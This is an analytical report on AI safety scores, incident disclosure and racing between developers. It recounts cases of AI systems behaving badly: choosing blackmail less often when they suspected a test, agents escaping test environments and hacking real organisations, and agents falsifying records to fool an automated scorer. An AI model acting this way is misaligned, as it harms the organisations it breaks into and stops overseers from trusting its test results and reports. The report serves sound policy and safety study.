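To see whether Claude Opus 4 behaved differently when it thought it was being tested, Anthropic asked it to consider whether it was in a test during its 2025 blackmail experiments. The model chose blackmail in about 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it stated that it was being tested. Anthropic didn't control what the model believed, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

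If the whole gap were due to awareness, scores could improve without any change in how a model would behave in real use. At those rates, a model that suspected a test in 2% of runs would choose blackmail in about 54% of all runs. The measured rate would fall to 45% if the model suspected a test in 20% of runs, as OpenAI's o3 roughly did by the end of the training stage that Charnock and colleagues described in 2026, and to 16% if it suspected a test in 80% of runs. A customer comparing the first and last of these models would think that the developer had removed most of the tendency to blackmail.

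More capable models are probably better at recognising tests, so test awareness may inflate the safety scores of the models that could do the most damage. It is also hard to measure, because evaluators mostly count the runs in which a model mentions a test in its reasoning, and a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's Hacker-Opus passed automated alignment tests in 2026 and then willingly joined a simulated attack, which is how a test-aware model might behave. This doesn't prove that it recognised the tests, because they may have missed the relevant behaviour.

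The effect should be smaller in tests of refusal, because a model has good reason to refuse a request for a weapon whether or not the request is real. It should be largest in tests of sabotage, deception and cheating, which are meant to measure what a model does when it thinks nobody is checking. The transparency index and SaferAI's assessment avoid the problem because neither tests models. The AI Safety Index is partly affected, because its reviewers rely on developers' own tests. Developers could help by publishing how often a model appeared to suspect a test and how its behaviour differed in those runs.

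### Whether crude scores change what companies do

Defenders of these schemes can accept most of these criticisms and still want the scores published, because a rough score may push companies to improve even if it is a poor guide to which model is safest. SaferAI argues that once one company makes a commitment, its rivals find it harder to call the commitment impractical. A company that matched the best rival policy on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Kolter likewise hopes that Gray Swan's tracker will start a "race to the top".

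The best evidence that scores change companies' behaviour is the new information that companies published for the 2024 transparency index. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer earned about half of their points from it. Companies also set up internal procedures for preparing the reports. AI21 Labs' score rose from 25 points in 2023 to 66 in 2025. Wan and colleagues add that the first edition of the index influenced the transparency requirements in the European Union's AI Act, so a score can also change companies' behaviour through the law.

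Many of the gains did not last. Between 2024 and 2025, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, though changes to the index account for some of these losses. Even AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used for training.

The changes since earlier editions of the AI Safety Index are harder to interpret. In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy. A year later, Anthropic had published one too. Meta also rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework. The index may have encouraged these disclosures, but American and European legal deadlines were also approaching, and the institute mentions them in describing the companies' fuller frameworks. Without a similar group of ungraded companies, it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the index.

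A scorer can also help a company that it scores. SaferAI disclosed that it had contributed to the safety policy of G42, which then came third in SaferAI's assessment, ahead of Meta and Google. SaferAI's advice may well have improved the policy, but readers should be cautious about G42's score because SaferAI was partly assessing its own work.

Companies can respond to a score by improving their written safety policies without changing what they do. SaferAI points out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its policy promised to share evaluation results. Under a scheme that grades policies, a company gets credit for such a promise whether or not it keeps it. Companies can also stop cooperating, as xAI did with the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026, and a low grade for not responding may bother them less than a low grade for their answers.

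## What incident reports reveal about shared risk

A developer that reports its incidents can look more dangerous than one that keeps quiet about them. The number of reports it publishes depends on how many incidents it has, how many of those it detects and how many it then discloses:

reports = incidents × share detected × share disclosed.

Suppose developer A has 20 incidents in a year, detects 90% of them and discloses half of those it detects, so it publishes 9 reports. Developer B has 40 incidents, detects 40% and discloses a quarter of those, so it publishes 4. A customer who compared the number of reports would think A was more than twice as dangerous as B, although A had half as many incidents.

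Changes over time can mislead in the same way. The table shows what happens to B's reports as the company improves.

| Developer B | Incidents | Share detected | Share disclosed | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 40 | 40% | 25% | 4 |
| With better monitoring | 40 | 80% | 25% | 8 |
| With better monitoring and more candour | 40 | 80% | 50% | 16 |
| With half as many incidents as well | 20 | 80% | 50% | 8 |

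By the last row, B has halved its incidents and doubled its reports.

A reader who knew both shares could divide by them to calculate the number of incidents, but outsiders rarely know either. B's first four reports imply 40 incidents if it reports one in ten, and only 8 if it reports half.

### Evidence from hospitals

In 2011, David Classen and colleagues used three methods to look for harm to patients in 795 records from three American hospitals. Together the methods found 393 cases, of which the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had picked up only 4, or about 1%. If staff had reported 3% of cases, the number of reports would have tripled with no increase in harm.

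Good management can also increase the number of reports. In a 1996 study of eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson found more recorded drug errors in the units where nurses rated their leaders highly. She thought nurses in those units were more willing to admit mistakes.

In 2015, Ann-Marie Howell and colleagues published a much larger study of nearly 5.9 million reports from English hospitals. They found no significant link between how often a hospital's staff reported incidents and its death rate or its patients' satisfaction, but hospitals with more reports faced fewer legal claims. These findings are a good reason not to treat the number of reports as a measure of danger, though they don't prove that a hospital with many reports is safe.

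Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of AI developers. It would be difficult because there are only a handful of developers and no independent count of their incidents to check the reports against.

### The disclosures of summer 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face the next day only as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to investigate odd activity on its own network, and a day later its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the models had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack and had found one of OpenAI's server names during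 its own investigation. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were involved.

The companies each had clues that meant much more once they compared them, a little like the traders in Plott and Sunder's markets. But OpenAI could have acted sooner. Its models had been leaving each other messages on an internal server since May. After an alert on 27 June, staff linked the activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the server offline, then resumed its cyber evaluations two days later. The formula treats an incident as either detected or missed, but here staff detected the activity and underestimated it. The public learned about the messages on 5 August, about 12 weeks after they began, when OpenAI employees spoke at a security conference.

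OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and it reported the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company began on 23 July and reviewed 141,006 test runs. Across six of them, Claude had gained access to the real systems of three outside organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April and had gone unreported for about three months, but Anthropic published them within a week of finding them. It had reached two of the organisations by then, and neither had noticed anything.

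Britain's AI Security Institute found a separate problem through its own monitoring on 28 July. OpenAI says the institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. The institute published its findings on 4 August. Digital Trends' *Meta confirms its AI hacked another company's system* reports the institute's finding that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions online 19 times across 122 runs.

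On the same day, OpenAI disclosed another incident, which it had learned about on 29 July from Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers. Meta announced a similar case later that week. It had also learned of its case from Irregular, according to a CNBC story relayed by 凤凰网's *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (2026).

Google took much longer. Its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May, and Irregular told Google in late July. Google confirmed it only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. A spokesperson said the company had notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) gives Google's reason for not telling the public, which was that Gemini had stopped before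 doing further damage, so the safety checks had worked as intended.

| Whose models | When it happened | When the developer or tester found out | When the public found out | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | An internal alert, then comparing evidence with Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's | From April | 24 July | 30 July | A search prompted by OpenAI's announcement |
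| OpenAI's and Anthropic's, at the AI Security Institute | By 28 July | 28 July | 4 August | The institute's own monitoring |
| OpenAI's, at Irregular | By 29 July | 29 July | 4 August | A notice from Irregular |
| Meta's | By late July | Late July | Early August | A notice from Irregular |
| Google's | May | Late July | 18 September | A notice from Irregular |

The order of events suggests that OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led to the discovery of several other incidents, including a second one that OpenAI had missed. Anthropic started searching two days after the announcement, and on 27 July it told Irregular what it had found. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI about the second incident, and it told the other affected developers at around the same time. Irregular was also conducting its own review, so Anthropic's message may not have been the only cause.

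This is probably the best evidence from 2026 that disclosures can pool knowledge about AI risk. OpenAI's news gave Anthropic a reason to look more closely at its own evidence. A burst of similar announcements could look like herding, but herding would have meant neglecting that evidence in favour of OpenAI's. OpenAI, Meta and Google then learned of their cases at about the same time because they heard from the same contractor.

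The disclosures also gave companies a chance to improve their image. Anthropic listed several ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's, including that it had found them through a "proactive review", and called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. OpenAI was more self-critical, describing the Hugging Face attack as a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop. Trevor Koverko, who co-founded a company that supplies AI training data, told CNBC that developers had no legal duty to disclose such results but had an incentive to publish some of them to get ahead of lawmakers and regulators.

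Even so, Anthropic included unflattering details. In all four runs of one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually identified its target as real but continued.

Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, after one of its researchers resigned citing safety concerns. The timing alone doesn't show that the resignation forced the disclosure.

### One contractor behind four disclosures

Four of the six disclosures in the table involve the same mistake by Irregular, which had given models internet access in a test where developers had told the models they had none. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular described the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as one issue.

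In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models escaped OpenAI's test environment on their own, so Irregular was not involved. The AI Security Institute's case was also separate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model then did things it had no permission to do.

Six disclosures therefore describe three separate failures. If warnings were right 70% of the time, as in the earlier pooling example, six independent warnings would justify more than 99% confidence that there was a danger, and three would justify 93%. A reader who counts disclosures mistakenly treats reports with a shared source as independent.

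Some observers warned against combining the cases. ComplexDiscovery argues that the primary accounts describe distinct failures of containment, configuration, authorisation and benchmark integrity, though people were tempted to see one escape repeated four times. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, wrote after the first two disclosures that two in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. But those two had different causes, so together they were better evidence about how well companies contain their models than any two of the Irregular cases would be.

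The Irregular cases are more useful as evidence about how models behave. Models from four developers each attacked real organisations after the same contractor made the same mistake. One of Google's breaches and one of Anthropic's happened because a fictional company in the exercise shared its name with a real one, so the two developers' models may have faced the same exercise. Irregular had accidentally run something like a cross-developer test. If only one developer's models had behaved this way, the others could have blamed that developer's training.

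The reports don't show what proportion of models or runs went wrong, because a model that had internet access and left real companies alone would not have caused an incident. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500, but in most of the rest Claude may never have had a real target within reach. The AI Security Institute's 19 actions in 122 runs came from tests with deliberate internet access, and one run could include several actions. Comparing the two rates is therefore almost useless for judging how dangerous the models are.

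The models also behaved differently once they had signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation, and published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model attacked a real company, then stopped when it recognised that the target was real. Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

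Irregular knew more about the whole set of incidents than any of its customers, but it told the public very little. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* referred to "a few interactions" in which models took offensive action in the real world. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* pointed out that the post gave no total number of incidents, and that Irregular had earlier declined to say whether there were any beyond those at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Google's case was still secret, so a reader who took that refusal as bad news would have been right.

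Irregular had an obvious reason to leave disclosure to its customers, because it might lose a customer if it exposed that customer's incident. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, says that outside testers depend on access that companies give voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side."

Google's seven weeks of silence could also have misled businesses choosing a model. In August, a customer worried about the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta might have switched to Gemini because Google had reported nothing. But in the Irregular tests, Gemini had broken into as many organisations as Anthropic had reported for Claude.

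Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests. That fixes the shared cause, so a fall in incidents of this kind would show that Irregular had made its tests safer, even if the models were still just as willing to attack real systems.

### Two accounts of the Hugging Face attack

Two detailed accounts of the Hugging Face attack came out on 26 August. One was OpenAI's technical report, and the other was *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research. These three had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out, so where the accounts agree, neither simply copied the other, although OpenAI supplied the data for both.

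According to both accounts, an unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of the research model. Tasks that may have been impossible drove the agents to look for ways to cheat, according to both accounts.

The accounts give different impressions of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that agents had inferred that the site might hold models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. A month earlier, Fortune (2026) had also reported that the models were looking for answers. But Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could fool it into accepting answers they had obtained by cheating.

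The motive affects what other developers should learn from the attack. If the agents had attacked only to get the answers, developers could reduce the risk by storing the answers more securely. Agents that try to mislead a scorer are more worrying, because developers rely heavily on automatic graders in safety tests. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents whose transcripts they studied had falsified part of the record of their actions. The cases they found were obvious, small-scale trials, but they could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

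They also gave the public a much better idea of the scale. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many of those 700 recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway because they thought it would help the group.

OpenAI's report covers matters that the outside investigators had no mandate to examine. OpenAI set the investigators' dates at 26 June to 13 July, and the parties agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well it investigated the incident or whether its planned fixes would help. What the public knows about the missed alerts, the main subject of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), therefore comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI had little reason to invent embarrassing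 facts about itself, so the admission is credible, but outsiders can't tell whether it missed other warnings.

Each account also had gaps that the other partly filled. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI instructed the agents to exploit one specific weakness in each target and warned them that any other approach would fail. This makes it hard to argue that the agents misunderstood what OpenAI wanted.

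The outside investigation was less independent than it looks because it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The three investigators used it to analyse the transcripts, which were far too long for them to read in six days. They warn that it often adopted the perspective of the agents it was studying, that it made errors they caught only later, and that they could not rule out that it had lied to them. A second investigation with another company's model would be a useful check.

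According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to go further. Independent researchers would examine whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause. Rivals would probably find the answers about training most useful, because they could check whether they train their own models in the same way. METR concedes that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

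OpenAI revised its account several times while it was investigating. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that these revisions are not a failure of public reporting as long as companies date and explain them. But many readers will have seen only the first version.

### What the incident databases count

Public databases track incidents over time, but they depend heavily on the press. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, noted that the AI Incident Database contained more than 2,000 reports, all of actual harm from AI systems already in use. It did not track near misses or weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited. A report is usually a news article, and several articles may describe one incident, so the number of reports partly measures journalists' interest.

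The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that builds its entries from news coverage. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers the incidents at three organisations in a single entry, with a summary written by an AI system. The entry is dated 1 September, although the incidents took place between April and July. A researcher who plotted entries by date could therefore place a problem at Anthropic in September, after the company had already found and reported it.

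Neither database could have included Google's incidents promptly, because the press didn't cover them until September. Databases built from news coverage miss any incident that a company keeps out of the press.

Even for a well-documented case, the total depends on what the database counts. Anthropic's July disclosure could be counted as one announcement, three incidents or six test runs. The Hugging Face attack could be counted as one incident or 700 agents. Two databases could use the same evidence and publish totals that differ by a factor of several hundred.

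Journalists also blurred the differences between cases. The headline of Chan (2026), *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, fits OpenAI's incident better than Anthropic's, since Claude used an internet connection that someone had left open. ETV Bharat contrasted Gemini with Claude, saying that Claude did not stop when it realised it was attacking real companies. That was true of Opus 4.7, but Anthropic's newest model did stop. The Hindustan Times headline described Google's victims as AI companies, although nothing in the article's account of the breaches suggests they were. Someone who classified incidents from the headlines alone would get the cause, the behaviour or the victims wrong.

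Companies know of far more incidents than any public list contains. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The six disclosures in the table describe about ten. The larger figure presumably includes many minor episodes that a stricter definition would exclude, so comparing the two figures doesn't show what share of incidents developers have disclosed. Readers can't judge how many were minor until someone publishes the definition and a breakdown by severity.

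### Who receives confidential reports

Developers may be more willing to admit an incident to a regulator than to the public. Several laws now require them to tell regulators, and the main industry body has a voluntary arrangement for sharing information between companies.

| Arrangement | Who receives reports | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | From 2027, an annual summary that does not identify companies |
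| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The state | 72 hours | Annual reports by a new state office |
| European Union's AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay, which the EU's code of practice interprets as 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | No routine publication |
| Frontier Model Forum | Other member companies | None, because sharing is voluntary | No routine publication |

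The California law might not have covered most of the incidents in 2026. It applies to "critical safety incidents", which mainly involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was injured in the Irregular cases and there was little sign of deception, so they would probably not qualify. The Hugging Face attack might qualify, depending on whether falsifying records to fool a scorer counts as deceiving the developer.

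The European rules cover a wider range of harm, including serious harm to property, and the code of practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It is less clear how the rules apply to an unreleased research model like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face, because the AI Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market.

A reporting law can increase the share of incidents that developers disclose, but it does little to increase the share they detect. Suppose the law makes developers A and B report every incident they find. A finds and reports 18 of its 20 incidents, and B finds and reports 16 of its 40. The regulator now has 34 reports instead of 13, but it will still think A is slightly more dangerous. B also benefits from not looking too hard for incidents, because it has no duty to report those it never finds.

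A regulator could correct for this if an outside evaluator looked for incidents independently. Suppose the evaluator searches both companies' records and finds 10 incidents at each. If A had already found 9 of its 10, its detection rate is about 90%, and its 18 reports imply about 20 incidents. If B had found only 4 of its 10, its detection rate is about 40%, and its 16 reports imply about 40 incidents. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

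The method assumes that every incident is equally easy to find and that the evaluator does not depend on the company's own monitoring. If both use the same AI system to search the records, they will tend to miss the same incidents, and the estimate will be too low. Ten incidents is also a small sample, so the regulator should treat the estimate as a rough guide, but it would still be much better than comparing the number of reports.

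Confidential reports help the public only if regulators act on them or publish something useful. The public could use an annual total of 34 to judge whether incidents were common, but customers could not use it to decide whether to buy from A or B. A rise the following year might mean more danger, better monitoring or a wider definition of an incident. Regulators could make the total more informative by also publishing how many test runs developers had searched, how serious the incidents were and how many had the same cause.

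Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, explain how people could use incidents and test results to update numerical risk estimates. They recommend tiered disclosure, in which different groups receive different amounts of detail. Anyone making such an estimate needs to distinguish one contractor's mistake from four unrelated failures, so at least one group has to see which suppliers each incident involved.

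Kolt and colleagues proposed a system of this kind in 2024. Governments would receive the most information, including commercially sensitive details about how companies develop and use their models. Other developers and independent experts would receive information about risks, incidents, near misses and safeguards. A developer would get its rivals' information only if it contributed its own. This would give companies a reason to take part, although a company could still report its minor incidents and withhold the serious ones.

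The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is the closest existing arrangement between developers. Its members signed an agreement in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of advanced AI. This could spread a warning faster than a public announcement, and with technical details that would be dangerous to publish. But outsiders can't see how much the companies share, so they may not realise when two developers are acting on the same private warning.

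Since 1976, American pilots and other aviation workers have sent confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details and puts many of the reports in a public database. People who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. NASA warns that the reports are voluntary and so can't show how often a problem occurs, but they do show how things go wrong.

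Anonymity would be much harder to preserve in AI than in aviation. A pilot who files a report is one of hundreds of thousands, but a report about an advanced model that broke out of a test could come from only a few companies. An anonymous account of the Irregular incidents would have been easy to trace once anyone knew which contractor the developers used. Every developer could still have learned from it in July to check whether its test environments were really offline, and the public could have learned, seven weeks before Google confirmed its part, that four companies had the same problem.

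## How developers respond to what rivals disclose

A developer that learns from a disclosure that a rival is close to it in capability may cut corners to get ahead, which can speed up a race. A disclosure can also slow the race down if it shows a danger in the technology they share, because the developer learns that its own model may have the same problem.

Suppose a developer will come second if it sticks to its safety plan. Coming second is worth 40, winning is worth 100, and a disaster would leave everyone with nothing. If the developer rushes, it has a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

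- If the rival is only slightly ahead, rushing might give the developer an even chance of winning as long as there is no disaster. Rushing is then worth 56 on average, so the developer rushes.
- If the rival is far ahead, rushing might give it only a 10% chance of winning. Rushing is then worth about 37, so the developer sticks to its plan.
- If the race is close, but a rival's incident report persuades the developer that rushing has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, rushing is worth only 35. The developer again sticks to its plan.

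The last result assumes that the rival's release is safe. If the winner's model has a 50% chance of causing a disaster whoever wins, coming second is worth only 20, so the developer does better by rushing. A warning therefore slows a developer mainly when the developer expects its rival to be careful too.

Many disclosures cover both a model's risks and its capabilities. When Anthropic said that Mythos was too dangerous to release, it also told its rivals how capable the model was. A rival could respond by adding safeguards, speeding up its own work, or both.

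The main theoretical models of AI races cover only news about capability. In these models, developers already know how the risk of disaster depends on what they do, so they can't learn about it from a rival's incident.

### When developers know how capable their rivals are

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's chance of avoiding disaster equals its safety level. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

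Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Winning is therefore worth less than *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. These are equal when

*s* = Δ/*e*.

This is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. If Δ is larger than *e*, the leader can be completely safe. If *e* is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.4, it chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. If it is ahead by 0.1, it chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

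The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a race between two teams. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and the maximum shown. A higher maximum means capability matters more and cutting corners matters less.

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
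| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The risk is always lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. AI developers test their own models extensively, so the last two columns are more relevant to them. If teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the most risk, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. If teams also know each other's capability, two strong teams will take large risks as well when their capabilities are close. But when both enmity and the maximum capability are low, as in the third row, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities.

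The highest score always wins in this model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck. They modelled two states racing for a dangerous military technology, so applying their results to companies is an extension. If one state's performance is ahead of the other's by *d*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 99% if *m* is 50.

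Emery-Xu and colleagues found that when capabilities are revealed, states that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. The first effect is usually stronger, so the race is less risky when both states' capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own. Public knowledge is riskier when small leads are very decisive, which in the case they plotted meant *m* above about 6.

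They illustrate both effects with examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States quickly built up its own. By the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Better information might have slowed that race. But when the Soviets launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States learned its rival was further along than it had thought, and it gave its own delayed satellite programme new priority. These two cases are too few to test the theory.

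Nobody knows how decisive a lead in AI is. If developers regularly overtake each other, a small lead is worth little, and publishing capabilities may reduce the risk. But if the first developer to automate its own research could stay ahead for good, publishing capabilities could be dangerous.

Developers could also make winning matter less. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the original model a promise by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits. If firms promise half and value each donated dollar at 60 cents, the chance of disaster in the earlier example with a lead of 0.1 falls from 80% to 68%. The paper also found that firms would rarely want to withdraw from the agreement once they learned each other's capabilities.

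### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why coordination is so difficult.

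In one model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Each firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. As long as either firm is still developing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. If the risk of disaster is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does.

In the model, both firms stop by a definite point if each can see immediately when the other has stopped. If the news arrives late, a firm that stops first loses ground to its rival, which carries on and prolongs the risk. If the delay is long enough, both firms may keep racing until disaster strikes, although there are also outcomes in which they stop.

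In one version of the model, racing forever can be self-sustaining if the average delay is longer than

(λ − α + β) / (*r*α).

Here λ is the rate at which disaster arrives during development, α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, β is how fast its rival's progress lowers them, and *r* is how heavily firms discount the future. With the values Fudenberg and Koh use (λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and *r* = 0.1), the limit is 15 units of time. Racing would cause a disaster after an average of one unit, so news would have to be very slow for the delay to matter in this example. The limit falls to 7 if λ is 0.6, and to 1.5 if λ is 1 and *r* is also 1. Firms therefore need faster news if they are more impatient or face less danger.

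Slightly faster news can also make things worse if firms don't trust each other. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and that an irrational rival would never stop. With the original values of λ, α, β and *r*, the outcome depends on the average delay:

- If it is longer than about 2.3 units, both firms may stop at once, because waiting for confirmation that the other has stopped would take too long. They may also race until disaster.
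- If it is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, each firm prefers to wait for confirmation. Since both wait, neither stops, and they always race until disaster.
- If it is shorter than about 0.6 units, it is worth stopping first, because a rational rival will soon notice and stop too.

Partial openness between distrustful developers could therefore be worse than either very little openness or a great deal of it. The numbers come from a deliberately simple model, so developers can't use them to work out how quickly they would have to share news in practice.

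### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

In September 2026, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published that month, models when two profit-seeking firms would do this without government intervention.

In this model, firms can move at any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is a risk of disaster only when the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of safety research. Pacing means both firms advance at speed *g*.

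The main condition is that each firm must expect to earn at least as much if both pace as if both race. If they would earn more by racing together, either firm could gain by abandoning the agreement. With the profit function that Fudenberg and Koh use for most of their results, the condition is

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

Here λ measures the risk from racing, and α and β mean the same as before. The right-hand side is the growth in profits that the firms give up by pacing. The table shows total discounted profits, as a multiple of the firms' initial rate of profit, when α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5.

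| Risk from racing (λ) | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing, but not constant racing |

In the second row, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve this by slowing down on its own. In the third row, the danger is so great that a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival always races.

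Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms know the risk. But the table suggests that pacing would become possible if an incident report persuaded both firms that the risk was 0.9 rather than 0.3, although they would still need to agree to it. Faster safety research would also help. If *g* rose to 0.75, pacing would be possible whenever the risk was at least 0.25.

Developers often use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can see each other's progress only after a delay. A firm that races secretly can then build a lead before its rival notices and starts racing too. With the risk constant at 0.9, their formula gives the following values for secretly racing.

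| Delay before the rival notices | Value of secretly racing | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.345 | 0.400 |
| 0.25 | 0.377 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.395 | 0.400 |
| 0.75 | 0.405 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.400 |

Firms cannot sustain pacing once the delay exceeds about 0.61 units of time, because the lead a firm can build in secret is then worth more than the profits it will lose when its rival retaliates. If the risk were 1 or more, firms could sustain pacing whatever the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay by tracking what developers are building internally.

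Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals often increases the risk, but they modeled a different situation. In their model, teams choose a safety level only once, so they can use the information only to decide how hard to compete. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep watching each other and respond if one breaks the agreement.

An evaluator might be able to confirm that each developer was keeping to an agreed limit without the danger of revealing how close together they were. The developers would first have to agree on how to measure capability, which would probably be difficult, since METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270. Pacing might also break down if a third developer refused to join.

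### What people did in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race like this. They paired participants recruited online and told each to act as a company developing a technology. They analysed the choices of 338 people.

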